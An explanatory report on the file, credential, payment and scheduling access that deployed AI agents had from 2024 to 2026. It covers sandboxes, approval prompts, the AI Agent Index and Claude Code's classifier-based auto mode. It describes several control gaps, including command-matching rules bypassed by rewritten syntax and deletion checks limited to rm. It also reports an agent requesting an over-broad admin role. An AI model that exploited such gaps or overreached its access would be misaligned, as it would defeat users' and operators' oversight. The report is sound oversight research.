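# What access AI agents were given, 2024 to 2026: files, credentials, money, connectors and schedules

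## What a permission profile is and how to read one

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses the next action and other software carries it out. It may read a file, run a command, click a button on a web page or send a request to another company's service. Between 2024 and 2026 developers released many such agents to the public, including coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet, and assistants that work in a person's mail and calendar. How much an agent can change depends partly on the model and partly on the access that the user and the developer give it: which folders, accounts and means of payment it can use, and on what conditions. A permission profile records this access for one configuration on one date.

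A profile has two parts, affordances and permissions. An affordance is an action that the agent's tools, network and accounts make technically possible. A permission is a rule on whether the agent may take such an action freely, only after approval, or not at all. A coding agent that can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) but must ask before each one has wide affordances, since those commands can delete a folder, install a program or upload a file, but narrow permissions, since nothing runs until the person agrees. Claude Code's Manual mode comes close to this. According to Anthropic, in that mode it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. If the user turns those prompts off, the permissions become much broader but the affordances stay the same.

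The same pair of terms appears in work on AI risk. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends that policymakers restrict both to what a task strictly needs. It argues that researchers have not agreed on which model capabilities are dangerous, or past what threshold, but anyone can decide today what to connect a model to. Access is also easier to record than capability, because measuring a capability takes an experiment, while a settings page often lists what an agent is allowed to access.

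A permission profile needs careful reading because an agent can have several ways to get the same access. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calls the actions open to an agent its action space and gives the example of ChatGPT and a user's Google Drive. ChatGPT can reach the Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser if the user supplies the Google login, or by running code if the user supplies an access token. A profile based only on the dedicated tool would miss the other two routes.

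### Six kinds of access

The cases follow six kinds of access.

- Files and shell: an agent with a shell can do nearly everything on a computer that the user's own account can do, so this access tends to bring others with it.
- Network: an open connection lets private data out and lets hostile text in, including prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or document for the agent to follow.
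- Credentials: a password, key or logged-in session carries its owner's authority to every service that accepts it, far beyond the machine where the agent runs.
- Changes to outside services: an email stays sent, and a deleted customer record may stay deleted, even if the user restores every file on their own computer.
- Money: a mistaken payment causes a loss at once, and some payments, such as cryptocurrency transfers, are close to impossible to reverse.
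- Running without a person present: nobody is there to answer a prompt or notice an error, so someone has to settle beforehand what the agent may do.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes a similar list for a permission system modelled on mobile phones: file access, shell, network, messages, credentials and calls to other tools. The list above has separate entries for money and unattended running because each changes the consequences of a mistake, even when the agent's other tools stay the same.

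Within each kind, it matters whether the agent can only read things or can also change them. Stein sorts tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. A connector that can only search a mailbox grants less access than one that can also send from it, though either can expose private mail. Most of Stein's examples of harm required action tools: agents in production have deleted live databases by mistake, and criminals have manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

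The risk from one kind of access depends on what other access the agent has. To leak a secret key, for example, an agent needs both permission to read it and a network connection to send it over. Anthropic therefore describes file and network limits together as the way to keep a hijacked Claude Code from stealing a user's SSH keys (files used to log in to remote machines) or contacting an attacker's server.

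### The baseline: software that suggests

The best-known AI products of 2021 to early 2024 had almost none of this access. GitHub Copilot, previewed in 2021, proposed the next lines of code inside an editor. The programmer accepted or rejected them, then saved, ran and tested the code and submitted it to the shared repository by hand. ChatGPT's code interpreter, which OpenAI opened to paying users in 2023, could run the code it wrote, but did so in an isolated workspace without an internet connection, on files the user had uploaded. The user downloaded the result and decided what to do with it.

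Both configurations are tool-like because the system reads or suggests and a person carries out every change. The interpreter qualifies because it made its own changes only inside a disposable workspace. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe a similar "copilot" pattern, in which the software stays in the background until the user calls on it and waits for approval before carrying out any action it proposes unprompted. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise describes systems whose outputs affect the physical world only after a person interprets them, decides or acts.

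*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, points out that chatbots often cause harm through a user who acts on their output, for instance by deploying malicious code the model wrote, while an agent can cause harm directly.

The baseline for the six kinds of access is an assistant that can use only the files the user opened or uploaded, and can run code only inside the isolated workspace, with no network access for that code. It has no credentials and cannot change outside services, make payments or run unattended. This is a simplification, because Auto-GPT, an experimental program from the spring of 2023, already put a language model in a loop with web access and files, and some ChatGPT plugins of that year could act in other services. But few people worked that way, and the baseline describes ordinary practice well enough to measure change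 against.

### Sandbox and approval

Developers have two main ways to limit an agent. A sandbox narrows the agent's affordances by using the operating system or a virtual machine to restrict which files and network addresses it can reach. An approval step narrows its permissions by making it wait until a person, or a second model called an approval classifier, allows a particular action.

In OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for Codex, the two are separate settings. The sandbox mode determines where commands can write and whether they can use the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Claude Code keeps them apart as well, and the two products between them supply all four combinations:

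| | The agent asks | The agent does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Sandbox on** | Claude Code with its sandbox set to "regular permissions": a boundary around shell commands, and the usual approval checks as well | Codex with a read-only sandbox and the approval policy "never": it can read files and do nothing else |
| **Sandbox off** | Claude Code in Manual mode: a command, once approved, can touch whatever the user's account can touch | Codex with "danger-full-access" and "never": no boundary and no prompts |

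A user can change either side of this table without changing the other. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes two sandbox variants with identical file and network restrictions, one that keeps the approval prompts and one that drops them for commands run inside the sandbox. A user can also keep every prompt while adding a folder to the writable area or removing the sandbox altogether.

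Approval rules and sandboxes also fail differently. Someone who approves a command sees its text before it runs, but approving a test script also approves whatever the script turns out to do. In a sandbox, the operating system restricts the running process, so the limits hold even when the command does more than its name suggests. But a sandbox doesn't protect anything it leaves accessible. In June 2026, Claude Code's default sandbox still let commands read most of the computer, including the folders where programmers usually keep cloud and SSH keys. It also applied only to shell commands, while approval rules covered the agent's other tools too.

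A weakness of approval is that it relies on the user's attention. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, cite earlier research showing that people grant too much access when prompts overwhelm them. They tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that the products tended either to prompt the user frequently or to use an automatic reviewer that the user could barely inspect or adjust. They found no way to set a policy for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

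Developers often use the sandbox to cut down on approval prompts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* guide recommends it as a remedy for approval fatigue. Codex works without interruption inside the sandbox and asks only when a task requires going outside it. The sandbox and approval settings are separate, but widening the sandbox can also reduce how often the user is asked, so a profile has to record both.

### Autonomy is a different quantity from access

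A highly autonomous agent does not necessarily have wide access, as the scale that Feng and colleagues propose shows. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same request, from a user who wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

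- L1, the user as operator: the user plans and drives the work, while the agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code.
- L2, the user as collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- L3, the user as consultant: the agent leads and asks for preferences or expertise. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over.
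- L4, the user as approver: the agent turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or a consequential step that needs a signature.
- L5, the user as observer: the agent produces the whole report alone, and the user can read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

The model, tools and computer stay the same at every level, and only the user's role shrinks. Feng and colleagues also vary access separately. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run in the background all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools can keep stopping for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy but far less access. Stein makes the same distinction, attributing a system's autonomy to how developers and users configure it, and its action space to its tools.

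A level therefore cannot replace a profile, because agents with very different access can share the same level. L4 would fit both an agent that reformats spreadsheets and asks only when a file will not open, and one that holds a company's cloud keys and asks only before deleting a server. A product can also have more than one level. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at L1 and the "deep research" function of the same product at L3 to L5.

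The names of the levels can also mislead, because the same name can mean different things on different scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely, and several versions are now in use for AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five levels from Feng and colleagues with an older scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the roles belong to the AI. On the older scale, "consultant" is level 2 and means an AI that does substantial work only when a person invokes it, while for Feng and colleagues it is level 3 and means the person, with the agent in charge of the work.

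### Default, maximum and in use

A product can have many profiles, and three recur in the cases. The default profile is the one a new user gets without changing any settings. The maximum profile is the widest the product's documented settings allow. The profile in use is the one users actually run, according to usage data.

A product's default permissions, its widest setting and what its users actually do can differ greatly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the default in the first half of 2026 as asking before every file write and shell command. The widest setting skipped nearly all such checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in that widest setting, so neither the default nor the maximum described what users as a whole were doing. Deciding which of the three to treat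 as the product's real profile is harder and requires looking at the cases first.

A product's default permission mode can depend on how the product is started. By November 2026, if nothing else set the mode, a new interactive session of Claude Code in a terminal started with a classifier reviewing actions in place of the user. A script that called Claude Code without choosing a mode started it in Manual. Because nobody was there to answer, Claude Code then refused any action that needed approval unless the script's owner had arranged for it beforehand.

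## What the AI Agent Index recorded about 30 agents

The AI Agent Index is a public database, compiled by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, that describes many agents using the same form. Developers' documentation, by contrast, usually covers one product in the company's own vocabulary. The Index has two editions, with cutoff dates of December 31, 2024 and December 31, 2025.

Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and colleagues published the first edition as *The AI Agent Index* (2025). According to its *Further Details*, they searched the web, the research literature and benchmark leaderboards between August 2024 and January 2025 and found 67 systems that met their criteria. The criteria were broad enough to include commercial products, university prototypes and robots, but each system had to take on a loosely specified goal, plan towards it and affect the world fairly directly.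 Most of the 67 specialised in writing software or operating computers. Each named system had one entry for all its versions, so the index could miss changes in permissions between releases.

For the second edition, Staufer and colleagues covered fewer systems in more depth. They used language models with web search to gather 95 candidates, then kept the 30 that met three sets of criteria:

- Agency (all four conditions): the agent works at level L2 or above on the scale of Feng and colleagues. It can pursue a high-level goal, which in practice meant reliably making at least three tool calls on its own (a tool call is one use of a tool, such as opening a file). It has write access to a computer and can choose among tools. It can handle a range of tasks.
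- Impact (any one condition): the agent attracts at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on GitHub, or its developer is worth at least $1 billion, or the developer belongs to a recognised group such as the Frontier Model Forum.
- Practicality (all three conditions): the agent is open to the public, works without software engineering skills and can do general-purpose tasks.

The 30 agents are 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise agents. The enterprise agents are mostly platforms where a business builds agents for its own workflows. Claude Code and Codex count as chat applications because the user types requests to them in a terminal.

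Because the index only included products with write access, it cannot show what share of AI products act and what share only suggest. It is also a poor measure of change between editions. The drop from 67 systems to 30 reflects stricter criteria, and the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* for 2025 reports that the researchers kept only 9 fields unchanged from the first edition, deleted 8, derived 16 from older fields and added 16 new ones. Tracking how permissions changed between 2024 and 2025 requires the products' own records.

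### How the researchers filled in the form

The 2025 form has 45 fields, or 1,350 across the 30 agents. Seven of the researchers divided up the fields so that the same person would judge a given question for every agent. They used documentation, websites, demonstrations, published papers and governance documents. Where they could, they also opened accounts and looked at the interface. They ran no experiments, and for open-source agents they read the documentation but not the code. An entry on approval therefore records what a developer has published or what the interface shows, and is not evidence that the product enforces the rule.

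A second person reviewed every entry, and the team discussed and resolved disagreements over 37 fields. The team then used GPT-5.2 to search for errors and checked the results by hand.

On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Of those contacted, 23% replied in some form, but only 4 of 30 gave substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues note that the response was better for the first edition, which included many agents from academic groups.

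Only a few of the 45 fields concern access. One records what an agent can observe and another what actions it can take. Others cover the approvals it needs, how a user can stop it, its guardrails (measures against harmful actions) and its sandbox. Credentials, money and running without a person present have no fields of their own, so these three of the six kinds of access appear only where an annotator mentioned them under another heading.

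### What the agents could change

Staufer and colleagues found that the actions available to agents varied by type of product. Four of the 30 agents work from a command line, where they edit files and run terminal commands. All five browser agents click, type and navigate on web pages. Eight of the 13 enterprise agents act through connectors to customer-relationship software, where they can update a company's records of clients and sales.

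These counts cover at most 17 agents. The paper gives no matching figure for the other five enterprise agents or for chat products such as Manus, so the counts are more useful for showing what types of access agents had than for showing how many agents had each type.

The AI Agent Index found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for nine of the 30 agents, mostly command-line and browser agents. That figure is hard to interpret because the entries describe different arrangements. The *Codex* entry describes an operating-system sandbox that is on by default, while the *Claude Code* entry describes one that the user has to enable. *ChatGPT Agent* runs on a remote computer that OpenAI hosts, away from the user's own files. In the entry for *Agent Builder*, OpenAI's tool for designing workflows, the sandbox covers only the component that runs Python code.

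Nine agents had no documented guardrails. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described guardrails that customers could set up, but no sandboxing or containment. Much of the protection on these platforms depends on the business that builds the agent, and a public index cannot record what that business chose. Consumer products more often came with limits already in place. Of all 30 agents, eight restricted their tools' permissions or the actions those tools could take, and seven had defences against prompt injection.

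### Autonomy, approval and stopping

The autonomy levels also varied by type of product. Staufer and colleagues rated chat assistants L1 to L3, because they typically carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. They rated browser agents L4 to L5, with little opportunity for the user to step in during a task. Enterprise platforms were rated L1 or L2 while a person designs the agent, but the deployed agent often runs at L3 to L5 and can start when an email arrives or a database changes.

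Some agents are exceptions to their category's range. Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent are both in the chat category, but their entries go up to L4. Some ratings are also based on little evidence. The AI Agent Index's *Mobile Agent* entry gives L4 to L5 for Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, which operates phones and computers through their screens, but the annotator could judge only from a demonstration.

The AI Agent Index reports that three of the four command-line agents require confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. The fourth may run commands without asking, or its documentation may be vague. The Index does not name the agents in either count. Four browser agents ask for confirmation only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents offer live oversight, such as a "watch mode" in which the user has to follow along during sensitive tasks.

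At least one of the four must come from outside the index's own browser category, because that category has five members and the entries for two of them, Comet and Mobile-Agent, record no approval step. The outside agent is possibly ChatGPT Agent, which needs the user's input to check out a shopping cart. The paper also gives Browser Use as one of two examples among the five browser agents, while the AI Agent Index website lists it as an enterprise product. These errors are small, but in groups of four or five, one misplaced agent changes the proportion substantially.

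Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four run autonomously without one: Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, a platform for automating workflows. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security company Adversa AI, states that a customer has no way to stop one running Breeze agent. The index records only that the researchers found no such control in public documents.

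The remaining six agents are in neither count. One is ServiceNow's AI Agents, which automate office work such as IT support. In their AI Agent Index entry, the field for stop controls repeats the text from the field above it, about the agent showing its reasoning and data sources. This looks like a copying error, and readers can't tell from the entry whether a customer can stop the agent.

### How detailed the entries are

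The AI Agent Index publishes all its annotations as a downloadable dataset and as a web page for each agent. Completed fields average 14 words. The table shows the action-space and approval fields from the entries for ChatGPT, Comet, ServiceNow and Codex. Words in quotation marks come from the entries, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Agent | Action space | User approval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "Text and images returned to user" | The user's next message serves as approval to continue |
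| Comet | "Actions in the browser" | "Not applicable" |
| ServiceNow AI Agents | "Edit data sources, return responses to the user" | "Resulting agent can seek user approval before continuing" |
| Codex | "File system, command line, MCP" | Read-only until the user trusts a folder; after that it can write there, and asks before leaving the folder or running something outside the sandbox |

Of these, only the Codex entry on approval comes close to a permission profile. It gives two defaults, the event that switches between them and the boundary at which the agent has to ask for approval. "Actions in the browser" could describe an agent that only reads news sites or one that transfers money out of a bank account. The ServiceNow entry records that the agent can change data, but not which data or who decides whether it seeks approval.

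Annotators were instructed to record more than this. Under action space, they were to list the tools with write access and note whether the agent could affect the real world without human approval or be configured to do so. Under approval, they were to note whether one approval covered all later actions and whether the user could revoke it. None of the four entries covers revocation, and at 14 words a field there was seldom room for this much detail.

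The ChatGPT entry describes a system that only returns text and images. Taken literally, this means ChatGPT has no write access and fails the index's own test for inclusion. But the entry also lists support for MCP, the standard through which agents connect to outside services. The annotator may have been describing ordinary chat, since ChatGPT Agent has its own entry, but anyone who sorted the dataset by action space would misclassify one of the best-known products.

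### What an empty field shows

The AI Agent Index uses three labels for missing content. "None found" means the researchers found no public information, "None" means they confirmed the feature was absent, and "Not applicable" means the question did not fit the agent. The Agent Builder entry, for example, has "None" for whether its agents identify themselves as AI to humans and "None found" for whether they identify themselves technically to websites.

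The distinction between the markers is less clear in practice. Comet is marked "Not applicable" under approval, which is odd because a browser agent can reach pages where approval would matter a great deal. According to the autonomy field of the same entry, the annotators had not come across a situation in which Comet asked for approval. That observation comes from limited use, so the marker's meaning here is closer to "None found".

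Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, about 17%. The gaps were most common in the fields on safety and on how agents interact with the rest of the web. Each agent had eight safety fields, and 135 of the 240 across all 30 agents were empty, or 56%. The share was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi agent each had information in one.

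One of the eight safety fields covers known incidents, and a blank there may mean that nothing has gone wrong, rather than that a precaution went undisclosed. The paper reports incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, so up to 22 of the 135 blanks could be of this kind. Even if all 22 were, 113 of the other 210 safety fields, more than half, would still be empty.

A blank field also does not prove that a control is missing. ChatGPT's entry has "None found" under sandboxing, although its code interpreter had been running code in an isolated workspace since 2023. Filled fields can be unreliable too, as the duplicated ServiceNow text shows, and some contain only a guess, such as "unsure, likely same as ChatGPT" for Agent Builder's compliance standards.

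The index measured disclosure, and a company can test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing, so how much to infer from missing safety results is a matter of judgement. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said the index shows a widening gap between the pace of deployment and the pace of safety evaluation. Two facts give the missing results some weight. Nine of the 30 agents had published results on capability benchmarks, often without comparable safety results, so at least some developers were willing to publish test results about performance. The companies also had four weeks to point to documents the researchers had missed, and few did, although those weeks included Christmas and New Year.

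The blanks show that, at the end of 2025, an outsider using only public material could not determine whether most of these widely used agents ran inside a sandbox.

### What the index leaves out

The index included only general-purpose agents, which excluded products sold and used only for programming. GitHub's Copilot agent was among the 95 candidates but did not make the final list. The coding products Cursor and Devin were not on it either. Claude Code and Codex qualified because they can do other tasks by writing code. The index therefore contains little about agents that work inside a company's code repository, although an agent that can merge code there has some of the most consequential access.

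The index included only publicly available agents, so it left out those that companies use only internally. Staufer and colleagues single out internal agents at frontier AI companies as much more opaque than the ones they indexed. An internal agent may have access to production systems that no public product would have when first installed, but the index contains no data that could confirm or rule this out.

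For platforms, the annotators described the most capable agent that a user could readily configure, so some entries are closer to the maximum setup than to the default one. The form has no usage data on permissions, so the index can't be used to estimate which permissions agents have in practice.

The Index is also limited by its cutoff date. The Claude Code entry lists approval for shell commands and file edits, which was accurate at the cutoff, but the default switched to a classifier later in 2026. OpenClaw, an agent that people host themselves, drew wide attention early in 2026. The paper mentions it when introducing the subject, but the Index has no entry for it.

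In June 2026 the index's website still presented the 2025 edition as the current one, and the researchers' paper was on the programme of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The nearest thing to a 2026 counterpart is Adversa AI's set of ratings, though Adversa AI is a security vendor, not a group of academic researchers. The ratings score each agent on its attack surface, its blast radius (how much damage a compromised agent could do) and its defences. Adversa AI's *OpenAI Codex Agent Security Risks* gives Codex 6.8, 5.38 and 5 respectively. These scores don't show which folders and accounts an agent can reach, but Adversa AI also reports that every cloud container in which Codex works shares the same GitHub access token, which the AI Agent Index's entry for Codex does not mention.

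## Claude Code: from approving each command to automatic review

By the end of September 2026, new interactive sessions of Claude Code no longer defaulted, on any plan, to the approval step that the AI Agent Index had recorded. Claude Code made edits inside the project folder immediately, and a classifier, instead of the user, reviewed most commands.

### How the default changed

| Date | Change | Starting mode of a new interactive session |
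|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Code | Manual |
| 24 March 2026 | Auto mode, with the classifier, opens as a research preview on the Team plan | Manual |
| 18–22 May | Auto mode reaches the Pro plan | Manual |
| 1–5 June | Customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud can opt in | Manual |
| 10 July | The opt-in step on those clouds disappears | Manual |
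| 14 August | The default changes for Pro, Max and Team plans | Auto on those plans, Manual elsewhere |
| 25 September | The default changes on third-party clouds | Auto there too |
| 28 September | The default changes on every remaining plan and provider | Auto |

Anthropic's clearest description of Claude Code's original default permissions came in its announcement of auto mode, an alternative to them. It called the defaults "purposefully conservative" and acknowledged that users couldn't start a large task and walk away, because Claude would keep stopping to ask for approval. A small website, corsummit.netlify.app, gives the date as 24 March, which fits the week given in Anthropic's release notes as reposted on jc-aiwiki.pages.dev.

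Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) records auto mode's extension to the Pro plan. Anthropic's notes for the first week of June (2026) record its extension to the three clouds, where users initially had to set a special variable. Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) reports that the July release removed this step. That release is the closest to a general availability date, since users could then select auto mode on every provider without a special opt-in, as long as they had a supported model and their administrator had not disabled it.

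Anthropic relaxed its advice on isolation over the same months. In March it still recommended running auto mode in isolated environments, such as a container or virtual machine. By September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None", with a sandbox or container as an extra layer of defence. Anthropic now considered the classifier adequate without isolation, at least for ordinary work.

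When Anthropic announced the August change, it left auto mode optional for Enterprise and API customers and planned to switch them within about a month. According to its changelog, it switched them on 28 September, a little over seven weeks after the announcement. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party manual checked against the software on 12 November, also lists auto as the starting mode on every plan. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual, as do scripted runs. Anyone who had already chosen another default kept it.

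It is less certain whether auto mode became the default in the other Claude apps. On 22 October Anthropic wrote that this would happen in most of them the following week for Pro, Max and Team users, and later for Enterprise organisations. The changelog for 30 October mentions auto mode in cloud sessions of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but does not show whether new sessions started in it by default.

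### The six permission modes

A permission mode sets what Claude Code may do without asking. The table combines Anthropic's September and November documentation.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and running read-only commands | The user gets a prompt |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the working folder | The user gets a prompt |
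| Plan | Reading, plus shell commands that the classifier approves where auto mode is available | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, edits inside the working folder, and other actions that the classifier allows | Claude Code blocks the action and tells Claude which rule it broke |
| Don't ask | Read-only actions and whatever the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses without asking |
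| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few actions still produce a prompt or a refusal |

Accept edits mode lets the agent delete files in the project as well as change them. In June 2026, Anthropic narrowed the mode slightly by adding a prompt before writes to files that can run code, such as the scripts a terminal runs when it opens.

Anthropic also keeps a list of actions that no mode approves automatically, even bypass:

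- an action covered by a rule that tells Claude Code to ask;
- use of a connector that the organisation has set to require approval;
- tools that need an answer from a person, such as the one Claude uses to put a question to the user;
- deletion of a "critical path", such as the user's home folder or the root of the disk;
- reads outside the working folders, if the user has blocked them;
- certain messages between separate Claude Code sessions.

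According to Anthropic, users can remove bypass mode's prompt for deleting critical paths by setting a variable named `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, available from version 2.1.311. In autumn 2026, this expanded the maximum access a user could grant, after the default had already changed. The check behind the prompt recognises only `rm` and `rmdir`, the usual deletion commands, so another program that deletes the same folder may not trigger it. Anthropic warns that the check can also miss some `rm` and `rmdir` commands.

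### Deny, ask and allow rules

Users and administrators can add rules for particular tools or commands. In the order described by Anthropic for its Agent SDK, the toolkit for building agents on Claude Code, each requested action goes through these checks:

1. Hooks, which are small programs the user attaches to Claude Code, can block the action. A hook that approves it does not cancel the deny and ask rules.
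2. A matching deny rule blocks the action in every mode.
3. A matching ask rule sends the action to a person, even in bypass mode. In don't-ask mode, Claude Code refuses it.
4. The permission mode decides, if it covers the action.
5. A matching allow rule approves what is still undecided.
6. Anything left goes to the user or to the program that runs the agent.

A broad deny rule therefore overrides a more specific ask rule. If a developer denies every `git` command and adds an ask rule for `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository, Claude Code refuses the push without asking. Similarly, if the developer allows every other `git` command but has an ask rule for `git push`, Claude Code still asks before pushing.

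An allow rule only approves actions in advance, though it is easy to misread as a limit on what the agent can do. If a developer allows only file reading and then selects bypass mode, the agent can still run shell commands and edit files, because the mode approves them before Claude Code checks the allow rules. The developer needs a deny rule to block those tools.

Another weakness of rules for shell commands is that they match the command as written. Anthropic gives the example of an ask rule for `git push`, which misses the same push written as `git -C <dir> push`. A hook can inspect the whole command, but the user has to write one.

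A change on 9 November 2026 made ask rules a less reliable checkpoint still. Since October, Claude Code had supported "mods", plugins containing code that runs inside Claude Code. According to the changelog, tool calls made by a mod no longer raise a prompt, even under the user's own ask rules, although deny rules and organisation policy still apply. The same release lets mods that Claude writes turn on without asking in auto and bypass modes. In auto mode, however, the classifier reviews the write when Claude creates such a mod, because the mod is saved to a protected folder.

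### How auto mode handles one action

Auto mode uses the same rules but checks the allow rules before the classifier. Anthropic documents this sequence:

1. **Rules.** A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule produces a prompt, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets it run. Claude Code sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as `Bash(*)` for every shell command or `Bash(python*)` for anything run through Python. It restores them when the user leaves auto mode.
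2. **Routine file work.** Reads and edits in the working folder go ahead. Writes to protected paths, including Git's internal folder and Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier. The first read outside the working folder prompts the user, who can then allow all later reads.
3. **The classifier.** Most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests, go to a second model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. It receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the actions Claude has taken. In requests sent by Claude Code itself, it does not receive the contents of files or web pages that Claude has read, so hostile text in them cannot address the classifier directly.
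4. **The result.** If the classifier allows the action, it runs. If not, Claude usually tries a safer way or asks the user. If the check returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.
5. **The fallback.** After three blocks in a row, or twenty in the session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and prompts the user. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. Once the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes.

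The return to manual approval is thus temporary and can last for only one action. When a scripted run with nobody to prompt reaches either threshold, Claude Code refuses the blocked action and Claude carries on.

Since 23 September, read-only shell commands have also had to wait for review before running when the review takes place on Anthropic's servers.

The classifier follows four levels of instruction, which Anthropic lists in order of precedence. Hard denials come first. The built-in one covers sending private data to an outside destination, and neither an exception nor the user's stated wish can clear it. To go ahead, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Soft denials cover destructive actions such as production deployments and force pushes, which overwrite the history of a shared repository. An allow exception can clear a soft denial. So can a specific instruction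 from the user, such as "force-push this branch", though a general request like "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push.

Anthropic describes a case in which one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked it because the role went far beyond the request. A fixed list of forbidden commands would handle this kind of error badly, since granting that role may be legitimate when somebody asks for it.

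The classifier's instructions are written in ordinary language, and organisations can add to them, for example by naming the storage and code repositories they trust. Claude Code does not read these instructions from settings stored inside a project, so that a downloaded project can't loosen them. An employee's own allow exception can override an organisation's soft denial, so an administrator who wants a firm boundary needs a hard denial or, better, a deny rule, which applies before the classifier runs.

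Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until they lift the restriction. The classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the instruction may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

Auto mode's permissions have changed between releases. Before version 2.1.203, it blocked every direct push to a repository's default branch, which usually holds the main code. By version 2.1.211, it allowed these pushes by default, subject to checks on their content. Over the same summer, Anthropic added many prohibitions, including one on merging a pull request that no human had approved. A profile therefore needs to record the version number as well as "auto mode".

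### The tester study

To justify the new default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people answering approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

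The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Subtraction gives the remaining cells:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
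| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table helps estimate how much a person would add to the classifier. If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, together they would have caught 943 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 it missed (about 5%), so 110 would still have passed both checks. Requiring these testers to approve everything as well would have interrupted them a great many times for very little extra protection.

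People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes among users.

Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so even careful users would approve many of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, which suggests that they scrutinize some requests much more than others.

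The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own database is at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The experiment can't separate these effects, so 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often developers in general catch dangerous commands.

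Anthropic also does not state how many different dangerous commands it used. If it showed the same few commands to many testers, the 1,053 human decisions would cover only those commands, and the classifier would have had far fewer distinct tests. The 89% could then change a good deal with a different set of commands.

The study's largest omission is the rate of false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% despite being useless. The nearest figure comes from Gusto, a payroll software company, where about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many blocks were correct.

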